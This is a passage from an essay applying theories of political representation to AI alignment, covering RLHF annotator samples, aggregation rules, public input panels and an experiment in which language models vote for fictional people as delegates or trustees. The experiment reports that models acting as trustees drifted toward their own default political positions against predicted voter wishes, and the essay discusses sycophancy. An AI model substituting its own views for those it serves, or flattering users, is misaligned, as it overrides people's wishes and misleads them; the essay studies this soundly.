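She also distinguishes two ways of producing likeness. A "microcosmic" assembly is a representative sample of the whole population, in practice chosen by lot. A "selective" scheme increases the number of members from particular groups that the existing system underrepresents, for example by reserving seats. A lottery may produce less able legislators, since it ignores skill and vocation. A selective scheme largely avoids that problem, but somebody has to choose the groups, and critics ask why left-handers and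 redheads shouldn't have seats too.

Mansbridge answers with three questions about a group's history. Does the electoral process leave the group with fewer representatives than chance would? Do its members consider themselves able to represent themselves? Have dominant groups ever deliberately made it hard or illegal for them to do so? If all three answers are yes, the group is a good candidate for representation by its own members until reform removes the barriers. A developer who asked these questions would have a better reason for recruiting extra annotators from one group than a general wish for diversity.

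In *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited* (2023), she writes that the four circumstances still seem relevant in most cases, and she agrees with a colleague that which experiences matter depends on the issue. A legislator who smokes may be more opposed to cigarette taxes, and so represent smokers without thinking of himself as doing so. A sample built from standard demographic categories may therefore miss the experience that matters for a given prompt.

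### Differences within a group

The political theorist Iris Marion Young warned that including one voice can suppress others. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives her example of a Latino representative who inadvertently speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Young thinks any representative faces this problem, because one person can't be identical to many. She instead describes representation as a "differentiated relationship", in which the representative and the represented stay distinct and the represented may disagree with each other. The encyclopedia calls her explanation of this relationship vague.

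Mansbridge has a similar worry about essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some identity that no outsider can have. Her remedy is to include several representatives from the group who disagree with one another. She thinks Black Americans were better represented in a Congress with both William Gray and George Crockett than they would have been with only one of them. Gray declined to support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget because he chaired the Budget Committee, while Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa.

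More members may not be enough for Young, however. Ferguson (2026), in *Justice and the politics of identity*, reads her as moving from groups defined by identity to groups defined by their position in a social structure. On this reading, representation alone can't emancipate marginalized groups, because the structures that disadvantage them would remain. For example, having a perfectly mixed panel of annotators rate a chatbot's answers about rent need not change who owns the houses.

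The 100-person example avoids the problem by stipulating that any member of a group can stand in for the rest. Members of real demographic groups disagree with one another, so a developer that recruits one person from each group, or averages each group into a single profile, will make the groups look more united than they are.

### Likeness of inputs and likeness of outputs

The likeness discussed so far is likeness of inputs, in which the people consulted resemble the public. There is also likeness of outputs, in which what the objective selects resembles what the public wants. A developer may achieve the first and still fall far short of the second.

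In the 100-person example, 55 people like A best, 30 like B best and 15 like C best. Let p be these shares and let q be the probabilities with which an objective selects each behaviour. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences:

d(p, q) = ½ × ( |p(A) − q(A)| + |p(B) − q(B)| + |p(C) − q(C)| )

A distance of 0 means the two match exactly, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. For an objective that always selects A, the distance is ½ × (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15), or 0.45. When an objective always makes the same choice, the distance is the share of people who would have preferred something else. An objective can reach 0 only by choosing at random, with probabilities of 55, 30 and 15 percent.

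| Objective | Distance from first choices | Expected total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.45 | 475 |
| Always B | 0.70 | 645 |
| Always C | 0.85 | 515 |
| Random choice, 55/30/15 | 0 | 532 |

The random choice reproduces the population perfectly but produces 113 fewer points of total benefit than B. It does particularly little for group Z, whose members can expect 2.3 points each, compared with 6 under C. C is the only behaviour that gives everybody at least 5 points, yet it comes last on likeness. The distance counts only first choices, so it leaves out how much people like their second choice and how badly they would suffer from their third.

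Measured by expected benefit, 70 of the 100 people would prefer the random choice to B, since groups X and Z both do slightly better under it. Output likeness is also clearly the right standard for some tasks, such as describing the range of public opinion on abortion. But if a chatbot chooses at random whether to refuse a certain kind of request, it will refuse one user and help the next for no reason either could recognize.

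Mirabeau's map describes only the inputs to a decision. An assembly may contain every opinion in the right proportion, but when it votes it passes one law, and the text of that law doesn't reflect the minority's opinions. Similarly, in RLHF, a reward model can capture the proportions in which annotators prefer one response to another. But if the penalty in the last training step is weak, training can still push the language model to give the top-scoring response nearly every time.

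Errors in the sample also affect each rule differently. The skewed sample that swapped the sizes of groups X and Y is at a distance of 0.25 from the population. Choosing at random in the sample's proportions gives a result at that same distance. Under a majority vote, the skewed sample makes B win, which increases the distance between the result and the population from 0.45 to 0.70.

### How large a sample has to be

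Input likeness depends on a developer asking enough people for their answers to reliably reflect everyone's. If the 55/30/15 split held across a whole country, a random sample of 100 people would lack a group X majority about 18 percent of the time, and A would then no longer beat C. With 1,000 people, the chance falls below one in a thousand.

But a chatbot's objective covers many questions. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) offers a theory for cases with too many people and issues to ask everyone about everything. Each data point records what one randomly drawn person thinks about one randomly drawn issue. Qiu treats both the preference datasets used in AI alignment and juries as samples of this kind.

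In the simplest version, every issue has two possible answers, and a policy is a complete set of answers. A policy's score is the probability that it agrees with a randomly drawn person on a randomly drawn issue. The developer can't observe this score, only the share of answers in the sample that the policy matches. If the developer can choose among very many policies, it may overfit by choosing one that matches the sample by luck and does much worse in the population.

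Qiu uses a standard measure from learning theory to describe this danger, the VC dimension. This is the largest number of issues on which the available policies can produce every possible pattern of answers. Call it V. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample score of every available policy is within ε of its true score, provided that the number of pairs is at least

(c / ε²) × V × ( log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) )

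where c is a constant that Qiu leaves unspecified, so the formula shows how the requirement grows and does not give an exact number. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the data needed. A more flexible set of policies also needs more data, which is bad news for language models, since they can answer almost every prompt differently.

It follows that a majority vote of the sample does nearly as well as a majority vote of the whole population. The policy that wins in the sample has a true score no more than ε below its sample score. Its sample score is at least as high as that of the best available policy for the population, and that policy's sample score is no more than ε below its true score. The winner's true score is therefore at most 2ε below the best policy's true score.

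This is a strong defence of sampling, but it has three limits. First, it assumes that the people are drawn at random from the population. If a developer recruits annotators from one online labour platform, more data gives a more exact picture of that platform's workforce. Second, the result depends on how much weight each issue gets, and in practice the developer usually sets those weights by picking the prompts. Third, Qiu's "utility" measures how many people prefer an option and ignores how much they benefit. In a choice between A and B, A scores 0.70 because 70 of the 100 people prefer it, although B provides 170 more points of total benefit.

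The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Qiu proves versions of it for rules that work from a sample. When there are three or more possible answers, no such rule can satisfy Qiu's probabilistic versions of efficiency, independence of irrelevant alternatives and convergence together. A larger sample doesn't help, because the conditions themselves conflict.

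### Whether a sample can have authority

Even a perfect sample shows a developer only what the public would choose, not whether the developer must do it. Coyne's distinction between extension, evidence and authority helps here because each role gives a different reason to care about likeness, or none.

If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the designers have no reason to make them resemble the public, and should expect them to resemble the designers. If annotators provide evidence of what a community thinks, they should reflect the community proportionally, as a poll's sample does. If they provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a response would harm someone, Coyne thinks diversity matters more than proportion. A group that makes up one percent of the population may be the only one able to foresee a certain harm, and one percent of the annotators may be too few to catch it.

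The authority role is the only one in which likeness helps explain why the designers should obey the annotators. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no authority over anybody. He finds it easier to accept that a randomly chosen, representative group could have some, and he cites philosophers who would choose political representatives by lot. His other condition is that the designers consent. They rarely do so explicitly, but he thinks their consent can show in how they set up the annotators' role and instructions.

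If developers accepted this authority, they could no longer screen out annotators who disagree with the company's own answers, because the authority depends on the annotators' independence. They also could not treat disagreement among annotators as a sign of poor quality, because a representative group should disagree when the public does.

Coyne classes "jury learning", which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, under authority. The method models each annotator separately and lets the user decide which groups should determine the verdict, and in what proportions. Making the choice of people explicit is better than hiding it in an average, but the user who picks the jury keeps much of the jury's power.

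The argument is weak where it moves from randomness to authority. The intuition that a random group is "easier to swallow" than a random individual may be widely shared, but it doesn't explain why a stranger who was never in the draw should accept the result. Coyne acknowledges that nobody voted for the annotators and that only the designers consented to their authority.

### Pitkin's criticism and the public panels of AI companies

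Pitkin thinks this view confuses giving information about people with acting for them. She writes that on the descriptive view, to represent people is to give accurate information about them, which "entails neither authorization nor accountability". A map can show a government where the valleys are, but it can't decide where to build a road, and nobody would hold it responsible for the road. She adds that the view leaves no room for leadership or creative action, since a representative who only reflects existing opinions can't offer new ones. It also doesn't address what happens to the opinions once the assembly has voiced them.

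Farrell applies this criticism to AI companies. His example is OpenAI's call for experiments in which a "broadly representative group" would discuss how AI systems should behave and reach a decision by a transparent process. The results would not be binding, at least at that stage. Farrell objects that the public has not delegated anything to such a group, which cannot bind the company and doesn't report back. The group will probably have disbanded by the time anyone wants to complain about its conclusions.

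He also notes that the panels discuss how a chatbot should treat public figures, a subject that companies find troublesome, but not who decides on the release of a new model or who receives the profits. With the political scientist Hahrie Han, he has argued more generally that many people in AI want a democracy without politics, meaning without the struggle over power and resources. The use of Pitkin is his own addition. In an explanation he calls highly speculative, he suggests that the panels are popular because engineers build compressed, imperfect copies of things for a living and so feel at home with a small group that stands for a large one. He believes that many of them are sincere, but Programmable Mutter also points out that a company can ignore a panel whose conclusions it dislikes.

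Mansbridge doubts that the descriptive view is as passive as Pitkin suggests. Having studied New England town meetings, she can easily imagine a random sample of Americans showing initiative, though less ably than the present leadership. She also rejects Pitkin's contrast between talking and governing, since people who deliberate together can do much more than pass on information. This answers the complaint about leadership, but members of a panel may show initiative without having any power.

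Pettit's distinction offers a reply. Likeness alone may give no authority, but people can still authorize a representative because of the likeness. They can authorize selection by lottery as well as by election. Jurors, for example, are chosen by chance and answer to no voters, yet they convict people on the public's behalf because the law gives them that task. A proxy of this kind is an agent, appointed because its decisions indicate what others would decide.

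Coyne answers the objection that annotators can't have authority over a company that set up their task. He argues that organizations can create bodies and then consent to their authority, as governments do with independent agencies. If a company promised to train on whatever a random panel decided, and kept the promise when it disliked the decision, Farrell could no longer call the panel merely advisory.

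Coyne's condition is easier to meet than Pettit's, but it settles less. It covers the company's relation to the panel but not the panel's relation to everyone else, who neither approved the lottery nor could reject it. A company can also withdraw its consent more easily than a government can abolish a statutory agency. OpenAI's 2025 exercise met neither condition, because the company kept the final say. Meeting both would require the public to approve the lottery, perhaps through legislation, and the company to commit itself before it knew the result. Likeness would then determine who sat on the panel, but the panel's power would come from the authorization.

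## The view that representing means acting for people and responding to them

A panel that had both likeness and authority could still serve the public badly, because its members might be careless or wrong about how a chatbot affects its users. Pitkin's own account starts from the observation that authorization, accountability and likeness can all be in place whatever the representative actually does.

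### Pitkin's conclusion

Pitkin concludes that representing people means acting in their interest while being responsive to them. Both the representative and the people represented must be capable of judgement, so representing is more than carrying messages or caring for people who can't judge for themselves. A parent who has a baby vaccinated acts in the baby's interest, but the baby has no opinion on vaccines for the parent to respond to.

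Pitkin calls this idea paradoxical, because the people represented must be both present and not present, and she recommends keeping the paradox. She writes that a representative need not literally act on people's wishes, but those wishes "must be potentially there and potentially relevant" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Suppose some nurses send a colleague to negotiate their shifts. She may accept an offer that none of them had thought of. She may even accept longer night shifts, which they said they didn't want, if the hospital offers much better pensions in return. But they will expect her to explain why, and if she comes back every year with a deal they dislike, they will reasonably doubt that she is acting for them.

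Pitkin's definition can be broken into four conditions:

1. What the representative does advances people's interests.
2. People's wishes can make a difference to what it does.
3. When it departs from their wishes, somebody gives them reasons that refer to their interests.
4. It is not persistently in conflict with their wishes.

A developer could check whether people's wishes make a difference by changing the inputs and seeing whether the result changes. In the 100-person example, behaviour A beats C by 55 to 45, so C would beat A if six people in group X came to prefer C. After training, the objective meets this condition only if the developer collects new data and retrains.

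Checking for persistent conflict means counting how often the system departs from people's wishes, separately for each group. Suppose a chatbot goes against people's wishes 20 percent of the time overall. The rate could be 20 percent for everyone, or it could be 5 percent for four-fifths of the population and 80 percent for the rest, who would have good reason to say that the chatbot doesn't represent them.

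Giving reasons is harder to automate, because somebody has to notice that the system departed from what people wanted and explain the departure in terms they can dispute. Checking whether the system serves people's interests is harder still, because it requires a standard for what is good for them that doesn't just repeat what they asked for.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about what representatives should do when their own judgement conflicts with people's wishes. A delegate follows those wishes, while a trustee does what she thinks is best.

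The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate position most strongly with James Madison, one of the authors of *The Federalist* (1787–88) and later US president. Madison described representative government as the delegation of government to a few citizens whom the rest elect, and he warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". If representatives respond to the varied preferences of a large and diverse population, the country depends less on their wisdom. (The label fits Madison only loosely, since he also hoped that elected representatives would refine the public's views.)

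His warning applies to AI developers too. An objective that follows stated preferences limits the damage a foolish or self-interested developer can do, but only if the developer actually follows those preferences.

The best-known defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), given after the city elected him to the British Parliament. A colleague had just told the voters that their instructions should bind their members. Burke agreed that voters' wishes should have great weight and a member should always put their interests before his own. But he thought a member who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them.

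His argument is partly about timing. Members of Parliament hear evidence and objections that voters, perhaps 300 miles away, do not. If the voters' instructions are binding, the decision comes before the discussion. An AI objective built from stated preferences has the same weakness, because annotators give their judgements before the conversations those judgements will govern.

Burke also concedes that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail over his. His case for independence therefore depends on political questions having better and worse answers that someone can find by reasoning. Whether two medicines are safe to take together is that kind of question, but how formal a chatbot should sound is mostly a matter of preference, and people disagree about which kind of question abortion is.

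*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects the old dispute over delegates and trustees with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A user may prefer a reply that confirms a false belief even when learning the truth would serve their long-term interests. Burke told his voters that they did not want a flatterer, but a system that follows users' immediate preferences too closely will flatter them.

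Burke's career shows that a trustee can come into serious conflict with the people he serves. The editor's introduction to another edition of the speech, *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, says that he went against his constituents' wishes on several issues. By 1780 he had no chance of winning, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. Bristol's voters could remove him as their representative, but they could not keep him out of Parliament. The editor thinks that Burke may well have been right on the issues, but on Pitkin's account that would not have been enough if the conflict persisted and his explanations failed to persuade.

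Pitkin thinks each side is partly right about what representation means. The representative must really act, as defenders of the trustee view insist, and the represented must in some sense act through the representative, as defenders of the delegate view insist. These requirements leave a lot of room for disagreement about particular cases, but they rule out a system that ignores people's wishes because it has estimated what is good for them, and one that never considers whether people's wishes will hurt them.

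### Rehfeld's eight types

Burke defended both using his own judgement and pursuing the good of the whole nation, even if that conflicted with the good of Bristol. A member could do one without the other, either by judging for himself what was good for Bristol or by obeying voters who told him to put the nation first.

The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2009 that the labels "delegate" and "trustee" conflate three questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The first is whether the representative aims at the good of everyone or of a part, such as one district. The second is whether the representative relies on their own judgement or somebody else's. The third is whether the representative is more or less responsive to sanctions, usually the prospect of losing the next election. Two answers to each question make eight types of representative. The table below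 gives an example of each, counting a single user as a "part".

| Aim | Source of judgement | Response to sanctions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Own | Weak | Burke's ideal trustee |
| Everyone | Own | Strong | A politician who follows her own view of the national interest but fears defeat |
| Everyone | Others' | Weak | A reward model that fits annotators' views of what is best for society and never changes |
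| Everyone | Others' | Strong | The same reward model, if the public can force a change |
| Part | Own | Weak | A system that acts on its own estimates of a user's long-term interests |
| Part | Own | Strong | The same system, if users can force a change |
| Part | Others' | Weak | A reward model that fits people's stated preferences for themselves and never changes |
| Part | Others' | Strong | The classic delegate, who obeys the district and fears its voters |

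An objective trained on stated preferences resembles a delegate in relying on other people's judgement, but the developer usually can't be dismissed as a delegate can and risks only losing customers. The objective's aim depends on what the company asks annotators. Asking which reply they would like to receive aims at the good of part of society, while asking which reply would be best for society aims at the good of everyone.

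A system trained to serve people's estimated long-term interests resembles a trustee because it relies on its own judgement, or on that of whoever supplied the estimates. It differs from Burke's trustee if it considers one user at a time. Adding up the estimates for a whole population would bring its aim closer to Burke's, although the total can rise while some people become worse off.

Responsiveness to sanctions is also narrower than the responsiveness Pitkin means, since a politician who fears defeat may respond only to the few voters who decide the election. Responsiveness is also possible without sanctions, as when a judge with a job for life listens carefully to objections and changes her mind. So an AI objective could meet Pitkin's condition about wishes even if no one could punish the developer, but people would then be relying on the developer's goodwill.

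### Burke and virtual representation

In Burke's time, Birmingham elected no members of Parliament. Pitkin explains why Burke thought Parliament could represent the city anyway. Bristol did elect members, and they represented the trading interest, which Birmingham shared, so a policy that was good for trade would help both cities. VoegelinView's *The True Sense of the People* defines this "virtual representation" as the idea that representatives can advance the interests of a constituency that did not elect them.

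It is probably the closest political precedent for an AI objective that claims to serve people who had no say in it, such as children, people who have never used a chatbot, and people whose language the developer didn't cover. Mansbridge describes a similar modern idea, surrogate representation, in which a legislator represents people outside her district. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such legislators sometimes feel responsible to these people even though they aren't formally accountable to them.

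The case for virtual representation is strongest when the alternative is to ignore somebody. Suppose the 15 people in group Z are absent when the others seek a consensus, and everyone present still insists on at least 5 points. Both B and C are now acceptable, but groups X and Y prefer B, so group Z gets 1 point instead of the 6 it would get under C. If someone present had refused B on group Z's behalf, the others would have had to settle for C.

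Virtual representation also doesn't require much goodwill, at least in Burke's version. Bristol's members of Parliament only had to look after Bristol's trade for Birmingham to benefit. Something similar may happen with a chatbot that refuses to help with fraud. Paying customers don't want criminals to cheat them, so a company that protects its customers will also protect many people who have never used its product.

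This argument fails where the interests conflict, as Burke's *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792) shows. Irish Catholics, who outnumbered Protestants by roughly three to one on his figures, could not vote. Burke argued that they lacked even virtual representation, because the people with power over them were "an adverse description" of people. Candidates had no reason to love, respect or fear them. Some landlords refused to rent land to Catholics, because only Protestant tenants could vote for the landlord's favoured candidate.

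A developer that claims to represent absent people needs to show that someone with actual influence shares their interest. A job applicant and the employer who buys software to screen applications may both want it to find qualified people quickly, but they have opposite interests in whether the applicant can find out why the software rejected her. An objective that satisfies the employer would virtually represent the applicant's interest in quick screening but not her interest in an explanation.

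The more basic objection is that no outsider can check what the interest is. Pitkin calls interests in Burke's sense "unattached", because they exist apart from the people they affect. They are few, mostly economic, and change little. A city takes part in the trading interest without owning it. If a Birmingham manufacturer complained that Parliament was ruining him, a member could tell him that he had misunderstood the interest of trade, and he would have no special standing to disagree.

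In the example with group Z, the stand-in knew that B was worth only 1 point to the absent people. If she had announced that it was worth 7, nobody at the table could have corrected her. An AI company's estimates of what is good for absent people have the same problem. The problem is worse if the company profits from the answer, as it might if it concluded that children benefit from spending more time with its product.

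The developer can publish its estimates and compare them with evidence about people's health, income or later satisfaction. It can also ask some of the absent people, though it would then no longer be relying on virtual representation alone. Pitkin's definition doesn't remove the difficulty. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that she never adequately explains how to identify people's objective interests. Relying on their preferences instead is also a problem, because people can prefer things they don't value. Her other conditions help somewhat, since persistent objections from the people concerned are at least a warning that the estimate may be wrong.

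### An experiment with delegates and trustees

Fulay and colleagues tested language models voting on someone's behalf in each role. They used two larger models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, and two smaller ones, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans, of whom 39 were Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents.

The proposals put to the models covered ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage and increasing immigration, and five issues on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and school vaccination. Each proposal also had a reworded version for which a "yes" meant the opposite.

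In the delegate condition, a model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored how good each result would be for that person, from 0 to 100. In one method, the model gave a short-term score and a long-term score. In another, it gave a score for each five-year period over 30 years. The researchers then combined the scores and chose the vote with the higher total.

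One fictional voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it gave a "yes" vote 55 points in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a "no" vote 75 and 50. If w is the weight on the long term, the totals are:

U(yes) = (1 − w) × 55 + w × 70

U(no) = (1 − w) × 75 + w × 50

The two are equal when w is one half. The trustee votes "no" when w is lower, as Maria herself supposedly would, and "yes" when w is higher, although nothing about Maria has changed.

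The method with six five-year periods multiplies the weight by the same factor for each later period. If the factor is one half, the last five years count 1/32 as much as the first five, and if it is one, all 30 years count equally. The researchers varied the weights in both methods.

They also asked each model, without giving it a biography, whether it would support each policy as good for society as a whole. They treated the answers as the model's default positions, which leaned liberal on the contested policies. The table below shows how often votes on those policies agreed with the defaults.

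| | Delegate | Trustee weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The models were judging what was good for each voter, but their answers moved towards their existing positions on what was good for society. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59 to 92 percent on average.

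On the issues with expert consensus, the trustee usually moved closer to the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 to nearly 100 percent. Among Republican profiles, agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 percent. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees make better-informed decisions where experts agree, but bring in more of the model's own bias where people's values differ.

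But the experiment can't fully separate these two effects. The models' defaults almost always matched the experts on the consensus issues, so a model that drifted towards its default would have appeared to become better informed. Separating the effects would require testing issues on which the default is wrong, to see whether thinking about long-term interests corrects it.

Some of the scores also look unreliable. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini favoured raising tariffs in 97 percent of cases but also favoured keeping them low in every case. It similarly supported both banning and allowing genetically modified food. The researchers suspect that this model isn't capable enough to produce stable estimates. The larger models generally did better but showed a bigger gap between the two roles, so the choice of role may matter more with more capable models.

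Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that, because no real voters took part, they can't say whether the delegate predicted people's votes correctly or whether the trustee served their interests. The scores may also miss part of what matters to a person. Another fictional Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and supports her family. The trustee voted for a universal pension because Margaret needs the money, while the delegate expected her to vote against it because she believes in self-reliance. Scoring out of 100 means deciding, without discussion, whether living by that belief is part of her interest.

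Of Pitkin's conditions, the trustee does worst on avoiding persistent conflict with the people it represents. For the Republican profiles, agreement with the defaults rose by 43 percentage points on the contested policies, so the trustee must have gone against at least 43 percent of their predicted votes. Most of this conflict was with one political group. The models wrote reasons for their scores, which could have served as explanations if a real person had been there to read them and object.

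A personal assistant could do that by telling Margaret that she seems likely to oppose the pension, explaining why it thinks she would benefit, and then voting as she decides. Fulay and colleagues think any move towards trusteeship should at least be explicit to users. Explaining and then following people's decisions is harder with an aggregate objective, because the same explanation will persuade only some of the people represented, and the developer still has to choose one behaviour for all of them.

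## Whether a formula can represent anyone

A nurse who negotiates for her colleagues, a member of Parliament and a neighbour at a meeting are all people. An aggregate objective is a mathematical function or a document, and it is not obvious that one can represent anybody. Some theorists think only an agent can represent people, because representing is something one does. Others point out that a painting represents its sitter without doing anything, and still others think it depends on whether an audience treats something as a representative. The disagreement affects which thing the tests should be applied to. If a reward model can't represent people, asking whether the public authorized it may be testing the wrong thing.

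### Why the representative might have to be the developer

When a political party wins an election, its members of parliament, rather than its manifesto, represent the voters. The manifesto sets out what the members promised, and unhappy voters can question them and eventually vote them out. On this view, an aggregate objective is like the manifesto. The developer is the representative, if there is one, and the objective is at most the developer's mandate.

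Authorization gives someone the power to act for others, but a formula can't use that power because it doesn't act. It also can't explain why it scored one response above another, though an engineer may be able to. Deleting it doesn't punish it or give it a reason to do better.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) supports this view by separating answerability from accountability. Engineers can make an algorithm answerable by logging its outputs, inspecting its logic and auditing its performance. Accountability also requires a person or institution that bears responsibility and that others can sanction, remove or overrule. The traditional model is a government minister who is accountable to parliament for every decision her department takes, including those she never saw. By that standard, a developer that publishes a thorough audit of its reward model gives people useful information,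 but someone must still bear responsibility when things go wrong.

The view also closes a loophole, because if the formula were the representative, a company could respond to every complaint by replacing the formula while keeping its own position.

Even if an objective is inert, a system that pursues it may book flights, screen job applications and answer questions about what it did. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes AI agents that serve someone as a tool, which only have to bring about a good outcome, from those that serve as a representative, which also have to be faithful to that person. Suppose an assistant can place a bet for its user with an even chance of winning £1,500 or losing £1,000. The average result is a gain of £250, so an assistant that maximizes expected money would accept, but a user who hates losing money would refuse. Over many such bets the assistant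 might make her richer, so it would be a good tool but a bad representative. Faithfulness may also require more than happening to match her attitude to risk. The assistant may have to be cautious because she is, and its developer might have to calibrate it to her.

A personal assistant is a good case for saying that a machine can represent someone, partly because its user can correct it or stop using it. An aggregate objective has no such user. If a developer calibrates one chatbot to 100 people, the chatbot may end up with an attitude to risk that none of them holds, and no single one of them can correct it. So the claim that only the developer can be a representative looks weakest for a personal assistant and strongest for a chatbot that behaves the same way towards everyone.

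### Portraits and symbols

Pitkin's descriptive and symbolic views of representation concern "standing for" people rather than acting for them, and they allow for inanimate things such as maps and paintings. A painting can represent Winston Churchill, for example, even though nobody can hold it accountable.

The philosopher Thomas Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, argues that "represent" has two senses. When a lawyer represents her client in court, the relation has two terms (x represents y). When her closing statement represents the client as an innocent bystander, it has three (x represents y as z). The lawyer is an agent, but the closing statement is only a set of words, so something can represent in the second sense without being an agent.

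An objective can portray people in this sense, and different aggregation rules portray them differently. In the 100-person example, the welfare sum portrays the group as one person who benefits most from behaviour B. The majority vote portrays it as a group that wants A, and the consensus rule portrays it as a group that can accept only C.

Fossen notes that people can dispute a portrayal by denying that it is about them, or by accepting that it is but denying that they are like that. Someone the developer never surveyed might make the first complaint about a chatbot's "public values". A member of group Z, who gets 1 point from B, might make the second about the welfare sum.

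A developer can therefore claim that its reward model represents the public by likeness if the model accurately predicts what the public would choose. The developer doesn't need permission for this, just as a newspaper doesn't need permission to publish an opinion poll. But predicting people's choices accurately doesn't give anyone the right to act for them.

A symbol can represent a group without resembling it. A flag looks nothing like its country, but it succeeds as a symbol if the country's people accept it. A reward model does badly by this standard, since few people outside the company that built it know it exists. A published constitution has a better chance, and calling it a constitution may help. A developer could test this by asking people whether they regard the document as theirs. But people can be fond of a monarch who signs terrible laws, so their acceptance of the document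 wouldn't show that it serves them well.

### Representation as a claim

The political theorist Michael Saward objects in *The Representative Claim* (2006) that Pitkin leaves out whoever made the portrait. On her account, he says, the map or painting represents its subject and the maker merely supplies information. He thinks politicians, parties and their speechwriters constantly create pictures of the people they speak for, and these pictures are always selective. He therefore sees representation as a claim that somebody makes and others accept, reject or dispute.

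Saward divides a claim to represent people into five parts. A maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object, which is a picture of the people. The people themselves are the referent. Before the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard and his advisers portrayed the British as deeply worried about immigration. The worried nation was the object, and the actual British were the referent. The audience was the electorate, much of which did not accept the claim. Makers can put forward themselves or something else, and Saward allows claims of the form "it represents", so the subject may be a thing.

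Simon Thompson, in *Making representations*, thinks the referent is an "unnecessary metaphysical flourish", because people can offer rival interpretations without appealing to anything beyond those interpretations. Fossen keeps the referent for a practical reason. If a company describes the public as cautious and a critic describes it as bold, they disagree only if they are talking about the same public.

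Other theorists also let an audience decide who counts as a representative. Andrew Rehfeld's general theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, identifies representatives by whether the relevant audience accepts them. On this view, a dictatorship's delegates can represent its citizens at an international conference because the other delegates recognize them, even though the citizens never chose them. The philosopher Wendy Salkin has written about informal representatives, who can gain that status without authorization from the people they represent. If journalists start treating an activist as the voice of her neighbourhood, what she says may affect her neighbours even if they never asked her to speak.

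These theories are attractive because they tie representation to power. Someone treated as the voice of a group gains influence over what happens to it, even if the treatment is a mistake. Rehfeld and Salkin are concerned with people, so applying their accounts to a formula extends them. But if a regulator took the scores from a company's reward model to be the voice of the public, and therefore consulted the model before making rules, the model would have much of the influence that a human spokesperson has.

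### OpenAI's claim to reflect the public

OpenAI wrote of its 2025 collective alignment project that it believed its methods brought the Model Spec "more closely in alignment to public preferences". Though fairly modest, this is still a claim to reflect the public.

| Part | In OpenAI's claim |
|---|---|
| Maker | OpenAI, whose staff designed the study and wrote the announcement |
| Subject | The Model Spec |
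| Object | A public that largely agrees with the Spec and wants some changes |
| Referent | The participants, the people OpenAI serves, or humanity |
| Audience | Users, researchers, officials and journalists who read the announcement |

Who is being represented is the hardest part to pin down. About 1,000 people took part, and roughly a third of them lived in the US. The announcement refers to a larger group, "all the people we serve", and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* goes broader still, saying that mechanisms such as collective alignment help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

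OpenAI picked prompts for which the ideal behaviour might be subjective. For each prompt, it generated three of the four responses to cover a range of realistic opinions and took the fourth from its model GPT-4o. Participants did not weigh principles against each other, and OpenAI acknowledges that they might, for example, have judged a response containing erotica without considering children's safety. The team concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. These choices present the participants as individual consumers who mostly agree. If the same people had met to argue about chatbots and children, they might have looked more like citizens in opposing camps.

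The 80 percent agreement figure also depends on the method. Participants never reviewed the Spec itself. A reasoning model applied it, and OpenAI says the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI has released the data, so a critic could use it to argue that the public disagrees with the company's rules a fifth of the time, especially about political, sexual and graphic content and about criticism of conspiracy theories.

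### How a portrait can change the people in it

Saward thinks a claim to represent people can create its own audience. The speaker tells people that they belong to a group, describes it, and claims to be the right person to speak for it. Some of them then start to see themselves as the speaker described them. Fossen illustrates this with a self-conscious king who sees a portrait of himself looking majestic. Seeing it gives him confidence, and he changes his posture and becomes majestic, so a portrait that was flattering when the artist painted it becomes accurate.

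A chatbot could have this effect on far more people. Suppose a developer concludes that the public prefers cautious answers about politics and trains its chatbot to give them. Users get used to caution and begin to find frank answers reckless, so in the next survey even more people prefer caution. The developer's objective would then match the public's preferences, but partly because it had helped to shape them. OpenAI calls a model's defaults "powerful". Researchers could look for the effect by surveying people before a change in the defaults and again a year later, and comparing heavy users with similar people who don't use the chatbot.

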